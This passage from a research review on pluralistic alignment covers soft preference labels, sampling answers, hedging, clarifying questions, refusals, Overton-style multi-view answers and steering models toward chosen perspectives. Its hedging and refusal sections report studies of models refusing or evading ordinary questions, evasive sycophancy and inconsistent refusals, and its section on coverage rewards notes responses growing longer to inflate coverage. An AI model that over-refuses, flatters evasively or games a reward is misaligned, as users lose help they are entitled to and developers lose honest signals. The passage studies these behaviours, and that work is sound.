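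Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is provably computationally intractable in general, even for one question with known shares. A rough match needs only a few reward models, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs only a sample. If a developer drew 25 annotators at random and had a faithful reward model for each, the typical error would be at most about 10 percentage points, however large the population.

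In practice, they train one reward model on the soft labels, another on the remaining error, and so on, up to eight models. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model limited to yes-or-no verdicts could achieve. That standard is easy to beat. On a 65–35 pair, a yes-or-no verdict has a squared error of at least 0.12, while predicting 50% has an error of only 0.02, and a Bradley–Terry model that predicts 65% has none.

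The better argument for an ensemble is that each reward model can be used to train an assistant with its own coherent outlook. Halpern and colleagues did not train those assistants. They found that the reward models ranked sample responses differently, though less so on a small dataset of summaries.

### Training on survey results

Surveys supply the proportions directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on political questions from Pew surveys and the percentage of people who chose each option. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance depends on how much probability is in the wrong place and how far it has to move. Adjusting the original model's randomness by the same amount on every question reduced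 the distance only to 0.17.

Open-ended answers were harder. Jo trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people name, for instance, something to read besides books. The distance between the model's answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means no overlap, fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The model also lost its creative ability on unrelated tasks. This is a discouraging sign for assistants, which mostly write open-ended answers.

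A model may contain more information about public opinion than its own answers reflect. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites earlier findings that the percentages a model states for a survey question are closer to the real results than the probabilities with which it picks an answer, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training models to sample from the distributions they state, using survey questions and draws from imaginary urns. On a separate task that required varied structured outputs, training removed 35% to 47% of the excess distance from the target, while the best method that changed only how the model sampled its answers removed 5% to 14%.

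### Who benefits from a random answer

Researchers who simulate a population need this kind of accuracy. One method in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) collects many responses from a model that plays survey participants and combines them into a distribution. The researcher relies only on that distribution, not on any single response. Sorensen and colleagues also justify distributional pluralism mainly by its use in simulating populations and piloting surveys.

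A user who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat gets only one response. Suppose users have the same preferences as the annotators, and the assistant gives P 45% of the time, Q 35% and R 20%. The chance that a user gets their favourite is

$$0.45^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.365$$

Giving everyone P would satisfy 45% of users. Sampling would also give 36% of users the answer they like least, compared with 15% if everyone got R. On the invented values, users would get an average of 2.1 from sampling and 2.4 if everyone got Q.

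A lottery can be a fair way to allocate something scarce, such as a donated kidney, because it gives everyone a chance at something only one person can have. Answers are not scarce, so an assistant that knew what each user wanted could give it to all of them. Without that knowledge, a lottery mostly leaves it to chance whether a user gets the answer they want.

Sampling can be fairer to groups on average. If the assistant gave P 25% of the time, Q 15% and R 60%, every group's average value would be at least 1.9, while always giving R would leave one group with only 1. But some members of those groups would still get an answer they value at 0.

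A better argument for sampling concerns the public as a whole. Slocum and colleagues worry that an assistant which gives the majority's answer 99% of the time would reinforce dominant views at the expense of minority ones. Sampling would prevent this, but so would giving everyone R. Sampling would also give 80% of users a one-sided answer, and they could not know that chance had picked it.

Randomness does help an individual who wants several attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use one technique and 40% use another. If only the less common technique works, an assistant that always follows the majority will fail however many times the user asks. They also found that an assistant trained with DPO kept giving the doctor in its short stories the same name, which doesn't help someone who wants ten different stories.

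The objections are more serious on contested questions. Sorensen and colleagues note that sampling answers in proportion to their support would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first excludes unreasonable answers. They also ask which population a general assistant should match. Prompting it to answer as someone from the user's country would not settle this, because that treats each country as homogeneous, as *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) observes.

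Halpern, Micha and colleagues think sampling is most valuable for creative work. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer, or a refusal where necessary, is often safer. They add that supposedly neutral answers can contain hidden bias, and that an assistant that refuses too often is less useful.

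## Hedging, asking and declining

An assistant that cannot tell its users apart could also avoid choosing between P and Q by hedging, asking the user a question or declining to give a view. A developer can adopt any of these as one policy for everyone, so a divided label need not lead to different answers for different users. But users may not get what they asked for.

### Ways to avoid choosing

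In the meat example, the assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-committal answer | "That's a personal decision, and people feel differently about it." |
| Middle answer | "Eating some meat is fine, but most people should eat less." |
| Clarifying question | "Are you asking about animals, the environment, your health or a religious rule?" |
| Refusal | "I don't give opinions on moral questions." |
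| Deferral | "This might be one to talk over with people you trust." |
| Avoidance | "People have eaten meat for a very long time." |

The non-committal answer and the middle answer are both hedges, but only the non-committal one takes no position. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill animals would reject the middle answer's moderate position along with Q.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines avoidance as giving related information without answering the question. In its example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the assistant replies with the ages schools serve. Fisher and colleagues warn that even a true fact can introduce bias, since a user told that schools currently get 30% might take this as support for that figure.

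R, the answer that sets out both sides, does not hedge in this sense. It leaves out the assistant's own verdict but includes each side's arguments. Some measurements don't capture this difference. *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1 to 5 and counts opposing arguments as hedging, along with caveats and expressions of uncertainty. A response that gives several perspectives genuine consideration scores 4. R would therefore score about as high as the non-committal answer, although it is far more informative.

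### How training produces hedging

Training can favour a hedge because nobody strongly objects to it. Suppose the candidates in the meat example include the non-committal answer, H, and every group ranks it second. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Against H | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
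| P | 50% | 65% | 45% | 45% | 0.513 |
| Q | 35% | 50% | 50% | 35% | 0.425 |
| R | 55% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.438 |
| H | 55% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |

H wins under Borda count and beats every other answer by a majority, though it is nobody's favourite. It wins for much the same reason as the medium-length summary did. H wins with both soft labels and majority labels, so plural labels don't cause this result. On the invented values used earlier, everyone might value H at 2.1, which is below Q's average of 2.4 and half the average of 4.2 if each user got their favourite.

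Real annotators may dislike hedges more than this. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, while other responses won 36%. An assistant trained on votes like these would learn to refuse less.

Developers can also cause hedging by rewarding balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike. Equally empty answers about Obama and Reagan would satisfy a reward for balance alone, and Phan, Kim and colleagues warn that such a reward pushes a model towards caveats, refusals and unresolved summaries of both sides.

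Their solution is to multiply the score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that a balanced but evasive answer scores low. They also train the model on separate prompts that reward only helpfulness. The model's balance score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, so a developer can improve both, at least as scored by a language model. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models only Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, balance improved but helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

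### When to ask and when to hold back

The best reason to ask a question is that the request is unclear. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) recommends asking only when the reply would change the result, because every question costs the user time and effort. One way to write this rule is

$$\sum_g w_g \max_a v_g(a) - c > \max_a \sum_g w_g v_g(a)$$

Here w is the share of users in group g, v is how much that group values answer a, and c is how much value the average user loses by being asked. The left side is the average value if the assistant asks and then gives each user their favourite answer. The right side is the value of the best single answer for everyone. In the meat example, these are 4.2 − c and 2.4, so asking is worthwhile if c is less than 1.8.

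This calculation assumes that the user's reply reveals which group they belong to. Asking "Are you asking about animals, the environment, your health or a religious rule?" would not do that, because someone who replies "animals" might want any of the three answers. Asking "Do you want an argument for one side or an overview?" would come closer. A clarifying question cannot resolve a moral disagreement, even when it establishes what the user meant.

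Models seldom ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that 80% to 95% of responses gave an answer rather than a refusal or a question, even though models can recognise ambiguity. The Claude models asked most often, but only for about 5% of ambiguous questions. Developers can train models to ask more. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates conversations, scores each possible question by the accuracy of the final answer, and then uses DPO to train the model to ask only when necessary. It also notes that a request can be unclear to one user and clear to another.

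A second reason to hold back is that the reward model predicts a large variance for an answer. On the invented values, Q has the highest average but also the largest standard deviation, 2.7, compared with 1.5 for P and 0.6 for R. This is a reason not to give everyone Q, but it does not favour H over R, which also causes little disagreement and tells people more. A large variance may come from disagreement about length or layout, where hedging would be pointless. And the best reward models in the experiments described earlier were not very good at identifying contested pairs.

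People are sometimes undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave people and language models dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models expressed indecision much less often than the people did. In such cases a hedge can represent human opinion more accurately than a firm answer, provided annotators could record that they were unsure.

### How automated judges treat these responses

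Developers often evaluate an assistant by having another language model judge its responses. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such judges recognise contested pairs, and their paper argues that an ideal judge would call these ties. The table shows how often a judge given the instructions from Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, picked a winner.

| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
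| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often for contested pairs as for agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat more cautious about picking a winner for contested pairs in general, but not for those with strong preferences on both sides. Like the single-score reward models, it was better at recognising when annotators were indifferent than when they were divided.

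The judge also tended to favour compliance over refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' contested pairs from prompts about harmful requests, when one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, responses that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71% of the time, while those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77%.

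For unclear requests, they used prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that an assistant should not simply carry out. A judge scored each response out of 10. Responses that covered several readings of the request averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The same pattern appeared in the WildBench prompts that the categorical model had rated most divisive. When the dispute was over whether to comply, the judge always preferred the complying response. Responses that asked the user to clarify an unclear request lost five times out of six.

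This kind of evaluation penalizes an assistant for declining to choose. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's prompts are unclear. An assistant that always asks for clarification on them would average about 0.3 points less than one that always covers several readings, even if both do equally well on the rest. A company trying to top the benchmark would have reason to train its assistant not to ask. The judge also scores a clarifying question before the user has replied, although its benefit comes only with the next answer.

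The judge could still be right to give the lower score. An answer that covers both readings spares the user a second message, so many people may prefer it. The two averages also come from different responses, and some of the questions may have been poor. To settle this, researchers would need to let users answer the question and then rate the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the unfair penalty, but developers would need a separate test of how their assistants handle those prompts.

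### How users respond

Kireyev used records of real conversations to measure how refusals affect whether users continue. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. He compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so. There was no clear effect in the other six. The requests all raised at least a slight safety concern, and many of the models are old. Sending another message also does not always mean the user is satisfied. In one dataset, persistent users tried the refused request again.

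Satisfaction can also be a poor guide. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. Giving a reason raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to requests that could be harmless or harmful. Responses that sounded cooperative but gave only general information, without saying that anything was left out, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Such responses may suit requests for dangerous details. On a moral question, though, people might like a vague answer partly because they don't notice what is missing, which is a poor reason for an assistant to give one.

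In the largest study of neutral answers, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated responses on 20 contested political issues, such as abortion and gun control. The "balanced" responses had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement, so they resemble R rather than H. The table shows average approval of responses written by GPT-5.4, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

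| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People liked the balanced response only slightly less than one that agreed with them, and much more than one that disagreed. On these averages, a one-sided response would get higher overall approval only if at least about 78% of users agreed with it, so a 65–35 split would not be enough.

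Balanced responses did less well on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced response was 26% lower than their approval of the response that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to people who objected to any mention of the other side. Balanced responses also drew more complaints of false balance than the models' ordinary responses. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

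### Whether hedging is neutral

The main objection to hedging is that it is also a position. Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible because the midpoint between left and right is a moderate view, doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and recommend that developers approximate it. An assistant might refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its answer as biased. Refusing is safe and clear, but gives users little help and little control over what they can learn.

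In the meat example, a user who gets no answer will probably keep eating as before, which for most people includes meat. Refusing therefore helps Q's side a little, but less than Q would, because Q also supplies an argument. If neutrality comes in degrees, the objection shows only that refusing is not perfectly neutral, and refusing can still be less partial than taking a side.

The objection is much stronger when a question is not really open. Presenting a basic right as a matter of opinion, for example, takes a position on it. Fisher and colleagues tested models with questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, avoided 16.7% of them and presented several viewpoints on another 68.8%.

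Refusing is also neutral only if the assistant does it consistently. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o the same trolley problem 1,000 times, in which pulling a lever kills one person but saves five. The model answered yes 303 times and no 207 times, and committed to neither 490 times. Whether a user of that assistant got a yes, a no or a hedge would effectively have depended on chance.

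Refusals also depend on language and context. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss popular votes. Gemini refused 98% of the questions when they were brief and in German, but 13% when they came with full context. Refusals can also favour one side. Phan and colleagues show GPT-5.5 declining to write a general attack on Islam but writing a long critique of Christianity in response to the same request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models' refusals depended partly on the political setting of otherwise identical requests.

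Clarifying questions can hide a refusal to engage. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined replies to unpopular opinions posted on Reddit. When models took no stance, they often discussed only the least controversial part of the post, and GPT-5 sometimes asked open-ended questions that changed the subject. The paper calls this evasive sycophancy, because it keeps the conversation pleasant without telling users whether their claim is sound. A clarifying question about meat is useful if it leads to a better answer. If the assistant would avoid the issue whatever the user replied, a plain refusal with a reason would be more honest and waste less of the user's time.

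## Presenting several views in one answer

Like a hedge, an Overton answer does not choose between P and Q, but it gives the user the case for each. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

### The definition

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of answer to a question x. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Developers can add restrictions of their own, for instance for safety. The Overton window is the set of reasonable answers:

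$$W(x) = \{\, y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x \,\}$$

A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its response includes every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. A single text can do this by combining all the reasonable answers.

Presenting several views in one answer is the most direct answer to the fragmentation objection, because one response can contain all the views in the spread. Every user can then get the same text, and the developer doesn't need to know who is asking.

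The response no longer shows how many people hold each view. W(x) is a set that records only which views are included, so a 51–49 split can produce the same answer as a 90–10 split.

Overton answers are also weak evidence that developers need plural preference labels. A 65–35 label suggests that both P and Q have support, but it doesn't contain the reasons people would give. The two Overton systems described below learned from collections of texts and lists of perspectives, not from divided votes.

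### The meat example with and without shares

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people think eating meat is fine, 30% object only to factory farming and 10% think it is wrong. An Overton answer without shares might be:

> Some people think eating meat is wrong, because animals suffer and most of us could eat well without it. Others object to factory farming but accept meat from animals that lived well. Others think eating meat is fine, because people matter more than animals or because meat is part of a normal diet.

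With shares, it might be:

> In a recent survey, 60% of people thought eating meat was fine, often because they put people before animals. Another 30% objected to factory farming but accepted meat from animals that lived well. The other 10% thought eating meat was wrong, because animals suffer and most people could eat well without it.

A user who read the first version could easily think the public is evenly divided. The second version corrects this, but some users may take the 60% as a reason to agree, even though a view's popularity is not an argument for it.

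Preference labels could not supply these percentages because they record what people would rather read. A developer would need survey data and have to choose which population to report. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each view, but add that models at the time struggled to do this.

### How far ordinary training goes

Ordinary training already pushes assistants towards presenting several views in one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after chat training. They asked each version 434 short questions on controversial topics, five times each, and GPT-4 sorted the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The original model mostly answered yes or no and often changed its answer between attempts. The chat model consistently gave both sides for most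 questions, and its responses were more than ten times as long.

Lake and colleagues also looked for information that training had removed. Responses from the original model that contained something the chat model left out were usually poor, so they concluded that training had hidden little of value. But GPT-4 judged both what was missing and how helpful it was, so a minority view that GPT-4 found unhelpful would not have counted as a loss. Sorting answers into yes, no and both also can't detect a third view.

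Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people directly whether they found their own view in a model's response. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Participants wrote down their own view, rated responses from eight models from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"), and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, and

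$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{all viewpoints found}}$$

A second version weights each viewpoint by how many participants support it. On gun control, for instance, participants fell into six groups. A response that covered only the view that laws should be stricter (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and about 0.66 with them.

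| | Coverage | Coverage weighted by support |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| A response that covers one viewpoint (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| The best of all eight responses for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a response that represented nobody outside the largest group.

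Some of the missing viewpoints belonged to very few people. Each question had about 60 participants, who formed seven to ten groups on average. On universal basic income, o4-mini covered one of six viewpoints, which was held by 1.7% of the participants, or about one person. Without weights, that person's view counts as much as the majority's. The low weighted scores are harder to discount, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that people in a large group may disagree about whether a response represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

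They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings, to test newer models without another survey. The newer models were not clearly better on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, against 0.36 for o4-mini, the best of the original eight. The predictions were usually close, but on these questions Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first among the original eight in the predicted ratings, whereas it ranked seventh in people's actual ratings.

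Coverage can also depend on what the user has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' responses with the separate claims people make in real online discussions. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. This undermines the main advantage of an Overton answer, which is that every user gets the same one.

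### Asking for several views and merging several models

The simplest method is to ask the model for several views in the prompt. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, tried adding an instruction such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." They found that this did not reliably help, and that the models often fell back on a rigid "on one hand" and "on the other" formula.

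Their alternative uses six copies of a small open model, Mistral-7B, each trained further on left-wing, centrist or right-wing texts from either news outlets or social media. Each of these community models writes a comment on the question, and a larger model then uses the question and all six comments to write one combined response. If a community is missing, a developer can add it by training another small model, without retraining the large one.

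The coverage test used a collection of situations, each with a list of relevant values. A separate model checked how many of those values the response expressed. For the two main models tested, merging the comments covered 27.8% and 50.3% more values than the best alternative. Human judges also chose the merged responses more often as the more pluralistic.

However, these gains started from a low base. ChatGPT's merged responses covered about 29% of the listed values, or 38% when the team added community models trained on texts about the cultures of different continents. The large model also still determines which views appear in the final response. On average, only 51% of the community models' comments were reflected in that response, and about a third of its sentences contained something that no community model had contributed.

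*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on health questions, where merging did worse than a simple instruction. Its test of Overton answers has 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, with about seven values each. The table gives their results averaged over eight chat-trained models.

| Method | Average share of values covered |
|---|---|
| Instruction to reflect diverse views | 30.5% |
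| No instruction | 26.1% |
| Comment from one community model, chosen for each question | 22.8% |
| Comments from all the community models, merged | 20.1% |

The instruction beat merging on all eight models, and even the plain models did better than merging on seven. The community models were trained on political and cultural texts, and Shetty and colleagues found that these models' comments missed many views on health. Merging therefore seems to help only if the community models can supply relevant information that the large model would otherwise leave out.

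One item in the collection, about someone who wants to donate a kidney but has only one, also shows a weakness in the measure. Shetty and colleagues preferred a response that mentioned religious taboos and access to healthcare over one that recommended professional medical advice, because it covered more perspectives. This person most needs to know that without the kidney they would depend on dialysis or a transplant, and a coverage score gives that fact no special weight.

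### Training with a coverage reward

Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained single models to cover several views without being instructed to, in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). They started from a collection of social situations and machine-written perspectives on them, which people had reviewed. Many perspectives repeated one another, so the researchers removed duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct ones.

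They then trained a model to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. In the next stage, the model wrote several responses to each prompt and learned from the differences between their rewards. The reward had three parts:

$$R = \alpha_1 \cdot \frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{reference perspectives}} + \alpha_2 \cdot \frac{\text{distinct perspectives listed}}{\text{perspectives listed}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

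The first part measured coverage and could add up to 1.5. A smaller language model matched the listed perspectives to the references, each at most once, so one vague sentence could not count as covering five references. The second part measured distinctness, penalizing repetition, and could add up to 0.3. The third rewarded a consistent layout with up to 0.2. Suppose the reference list has five perspectives, and a response lists four, of which three match and two are near-duplicates. Its coverage is 3/5 and its distinctness is 3/4.

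Without the penalty for repetition, responses kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues describe as a way of inflating coverage without adding new perspectives. But when they gave the penalty the same weight as coverage, coverage on prompts with five references fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The table compares the trained 8-billion-parameter model with others on two tests. The first uses perspectives from the same collection as the training data and is scored from 0 to 100. The second adapts the survey questions of Poole-Dayan and colleagues and is scored from 0 to 1 by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

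| Model | Perspectives from the training collection | Viewpoints from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to cover views, no instruction | 47.2 | 0.43 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several views | 34.0 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.44 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests. It beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on the first but not on the second, where the viewpoints came from people. Some of the gain on the first test may therefore come from learning how this collection phrases its perspectives. Even the best score on the survey questions was below half.

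A response can also mention the right topics without stating anyone's view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by models and by people. Gemini 2.5, prompted to write as different people, covered 98% of the topics that readers raised, but every model covered a far smaller share of their perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics that real reviewers raised. Similarly, an answer about meat could mention health, tradition and animal suffering without describing someone who accepts hunting but rejects farming.

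### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again on which are reasonable, keeping those with a minimum level of support. Experts could judge instead, but that would be hard to do for many questions.

The choice of threshold determines which views the answer includes. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a reasonable answer as one that the majority of the population would agree with. In the invented survey about meat, only the view that eating it is fine passes that test, so the "Overton answer" would give only the majority's opinion. A minimum of 10% would include all three views, while a minimum of 20% would exclude the view that eating meat is wrong, which is P's position.

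Measuring only coverage also gives a model no reason to leave anything out. Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring precision too, the share of views in a response that are reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that coverage must be combined with validity. If an answer about meat gave all three views from the survey and added that animals don't feel pain, its coverage would be 3/3 and its precision 3/4. The reward in Fu and colleagues would not penalize the added claim, because the claim doesn't lower coverage and counts as distinct, even though it matches no reference.

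The answer also depends on whose opinions the developer surveys. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited only Americans and warn against treating their scores as universal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the set of views vary between groups. That may be more accurate, but the assistant would then need to know which group's set of views applies to the user, and an Overton answer was supposed to make that unnecessary.

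### False balance

False balance means presenting a settled question as open, or a marginal view as a serious rival. Sorensen and colleagues list it as a risk when developers define the window badly. It can happen with some of the questions Lake and colleagues used, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Under their classification, a response that gave both sides would count as more pluralistic than "no".

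The definition guards against this only if the developer first checks whether a question has a correct answer. If 30% of the public rejected a well-established fact, their view would still meet the "significant swaths" test. The same conversation can contain both kinds of question. Evidence can mostly settle whether a vaccine works, but whether a government should require it also depends on how people weigh autonomy against a duty to protect others.

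Reporting the share of people who hold each view works well for questions of value, but not for questions of fact. "30% of people doubt this" can be accurate and still mislead a user who wants to know whether the doubt is justified. On factual questions, the assistant should say how strong the evidence is.

A careful developer can avoid most false balance, but has to decide which questions are open. Overton answers appeared to remove this kind of choice. The choice is at least visible, because users can see which views an answer includes and ask about others.

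### Length and order

Covering every view takes space. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found an average of 9.6 viewpoints on their political questions. At 30 words each, covering them all would take nearly 290 words, which is a lot to read on a phone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses a similar measure to assess how well a statement represents different political factions, notes that longer texts could inflate coverage. A developer who rewards coverage should also check response length.

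Not everyone reads to the end. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) studies how to choose arguments for people who take part in deliberative polling, in which participants consider the arguments on an issue before giving their opinion. Besides total coverage, it measures how much a reader has seen after the first m arguments:

$$p(m) = \frac{\text{reasons covered by the first } m \text{ arguments}}{\text{all reasons to cover}}$$

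In both answers about meat, p(1) is 1/3, p(2) is 2/3 and p(3) is 1. But a user who read only the first sentence would learn from one answer that some people think eating meat is wrong, and from the other that most think it is fine. An assistant could vary the order at random, or begin with a sentence that names all the positions and then explain each. The second seems better, because even a user who read only the first sentence would learn that there are three positions.

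### Requests that need an action

An Overton answer suits a user who wants to know what people think or needs help thinking something through. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for advice, as does the 2026 survey by Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, and both papers note that it requires long responses.

Many requests can't be met by presenting several views. An assistant asked to order lunch for a meeting has to decide whether to order meat, although it could order both meat and meatless meals or ask about diets first. If a user wants a speech against factory farming, a speech that gives equal time to its defenders fails the request. An assistant moderating a website has to either remove a comment or leave it up.

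A user who asks a question of opinion may want an answer that takes one view. For example, someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat may already know the arguments and want the strongest case for one position, or a recommendation about what to do. An Overton answer would only repeat what that user knows. An assistant that can argue from a perspective the user chooses would serve them better.

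## Steering one model toward a chosen perspective

An assistant that can argue from a chosen perspective needs two inputs, a question and a perspective. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define steerability in these terms. Let A be a set of perspectives, such as cultures, schools of philosophy or single values like loyalty. A model M is steerable with respect to A if, for every question x and every perspective a in A,

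$$M(x, a) \text{ faithfully reflects } a$$

A response faithfully reflects a perspective if it is consistent with it or follows from it.

An ordinary policy gives each response a probability that depends only on the question, π(y | x). A steerable model learns π(y | x, a), which amounts to many policies in one network, and the user or operator picks one by supplying a. In the meat example, a request to argue from animal rights should produce P, one to argue from tradition and personal freedom should produce Q, and one for an overview should produce R.

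Some perspectives don't determine a single answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues point out that a particular ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while members of a population can disagree. Many Buddhists eat meat and many do not, so telling a model to answer as a Buddhist would doesn't determine what it should say about eating meat.

### What the labels need to record

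A soft label cannot teach a model to answer from a chosen perspective, because a 65–35 split doesn't show which perspective goes with which vote. In the meat example, recording each voter's perspective would separate the split into three groups that always prefer P to Q and a fourth that always prefers Q.

Real records would be less tidy but would still help. If 90% of the people who say they put animals first choose P, the best score gap for that perspective is 2.20, compared with 0.62 for the pooled votes. This answers the dilution objection well, since the pooled gap is small partly because it mixes people who want different things. However, each perspective has fewer votes to learn from.

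The record could be an annotator's stated beliefs or an identifier that links all of one person's judgments. It could also describe the responses instead of the people, for instance by noting that an answer appeals to fairness. A developer can use labels that describe responses to steer a model without knowing who prefers what. Steerability is therefore a reason to collect richer labels, but not necessarily distributional ones.

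### Instructions and value profiles

In the simplest method, the user or operator describes a perspective in the prompt, and the model answers from it. This needs no new training, but the answer depends on what the model already associates with the description.

A value profile is a description, in ordinary language, of what one person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes the profile from some of a person's past ratings. Another model uses the profile to predict the probability of each rating the person might give a new item. The researchers trained only the predicting model. They chose datasets that identify annotators because the method requires knowing which ratings came from the same person.

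To measure how much a profile preserves, they compared prediction errors on new ratings:

$$\text{share preserved} = \frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{examples}}}$$

L is the model's error, measured with no information about the person, with the profile, and with the original ratings. If the errors were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, the profile would preserve 75% of the useful information. The best profiles preserved over 70% on all four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments.

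The profiles also changed predictions in sensible ways. When asked about someone who chooses not to get a vaccine, the model gave the rating "moral" a 92% chance if the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a 94% chance if it stressed the collective good.

A developer may need only a few profiles for some topics. When the researchers sorted people into eight groups with one shared profile each, predictions on political opinions and toxicity were roughly as good as with individual profiles. Grouping hurt predictions much more on hate speech and moral judgments. The moral dataset treats each value as if it were an annotator, so its result is weak evidence about how many kinds of people there are.

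These experiments tested whether a profile predicts someone's choice among fixed options, not whether an assistant can write an answer that the person would recognise as their own view. A profile is also a guess, since several sets of values could explain the same ratings, but people can read and correct it.

### Scoring answers against a target

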